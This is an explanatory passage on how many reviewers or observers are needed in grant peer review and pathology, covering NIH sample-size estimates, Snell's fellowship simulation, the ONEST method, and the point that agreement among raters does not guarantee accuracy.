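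The number of reviewers needed depends just as much on how precise the average score must be. In *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) argued that the NIH would need far more than the four reviewers per application that its advisers recommended, with estimates as high as 38,416. The usual sample-size formula gives exactly this number if scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the average must be accurate to within 0.01 points. Accuracy to within half a point would take only 16 reviewers.

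Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, recommended five reviewers per application, based on 100 applications for Canadian research fellowships with nine independent scores each. Snell simulated panels of one to 21 reviewers by repeatedly drawing from each application's nine scores, allowing repeats, and selecting the applications with the highest averages for funding. Snell then compared the decisions at each panel size with those at the next size up, and found that agreement improved little beyond about five reviewers.

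This comparison makes small panels look more repeatable than they are, because each larger panel appears to be the smaller one plus one more score. Even if scores were random numbers from a bell curve and half of the applications were funded, four reviewers and the same four plus a fifth would agree with a kappa of 0.70, above the 0.61 that Snell treats as substantial. Drawing 21 scores from the same nine also can't show what 21 different reviewers would decide. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites similar work on another funding scheme that put the best number of reviewers at 11.

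Snell also recommends spending further effort only on applications in the middle, much as the 2+1 rule does with disputed videos. For five reviewers and a 25% success rate, Snell suggests immediately rejecting the bottom 45% and funding the top 5%, then reviewing the remaining half further.

### Repeatable but wrong

A larger panel can be more repeatable without being more accurate. In the mixed set at the start of this section, two single raters agree on 81.5% of items, and two separate panels of seven agree on 92%. Yet one rater and a panel of seven are both right 80% of the time, because the larger panels mostly make the same mistakes on the misleading items.

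Poor repeatability limits accuracy, however, because the correlation between a panel's average score and true quality can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Forscher and colleagues estimate this limit at 0.45 with three reviewers and 0.71 with 12. Their reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. Forscher and colleagues point out that such shortcuts are reliable but not necessarily valid.

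*ONEST* (Observers Needed to Evaluate Subjective Tests) measures only agreement. Researchers arrange the observers in 100 random orders and, for each order, plot the share of cases on which the first two observers agree, then the first three all agree, and so on. Each curve can only fall or stay level, and researchers look for the number of observers at which the lowest curve levels off.

The ONEST method shows how many observers a study needs to avoid overstating agreement. *The additional value of ONEST (Observers Needed to Evaluate Subjective Tests)* reports that a claim of 95% agreement on one breast cancer test was based on only two observers.

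In *ONEST (Observers Needed to Evaluate Subjective Tests) Analysis of Stromal Tumour-Infiltrating Lymphocytes*, Cserni, Kilmartin and colleagues (2023) applied the method to pathologists' estimates of how much of the tissue around breast tumours was filled with immune cells. They concluded that six to nine observers usually give a good estimate of agreement. The exact number is unstable, though, since three sets of random orderings of the same 21 pathologists gave 7, 9 and 5.

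Full agreement is also a much stricter test than a reliable average, because one dissenter breaks unanimity but barely changes the average of a large panel. In *Diagnostic performance and inter-observer reproducibility of glomerular PLA2R immunohistochemistry*, seven observers scored a stain in kidney biopsies. With one laboratory method, their average score had a reliability of 0.96, but at one cut-off all seven agreed on only 60% of cases.

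The ONEST method doesn't use a reference standard, so if every pathologist made the same mistakes, it would show perfect agreement and suggest that two observers were enough. The university news release *New method developed to improve accuracy of disease diagnosis* (Mitchell, 2022) nevertheless says that ONEST finds the "optimal number of pathologists needed for a correct diagnosis".
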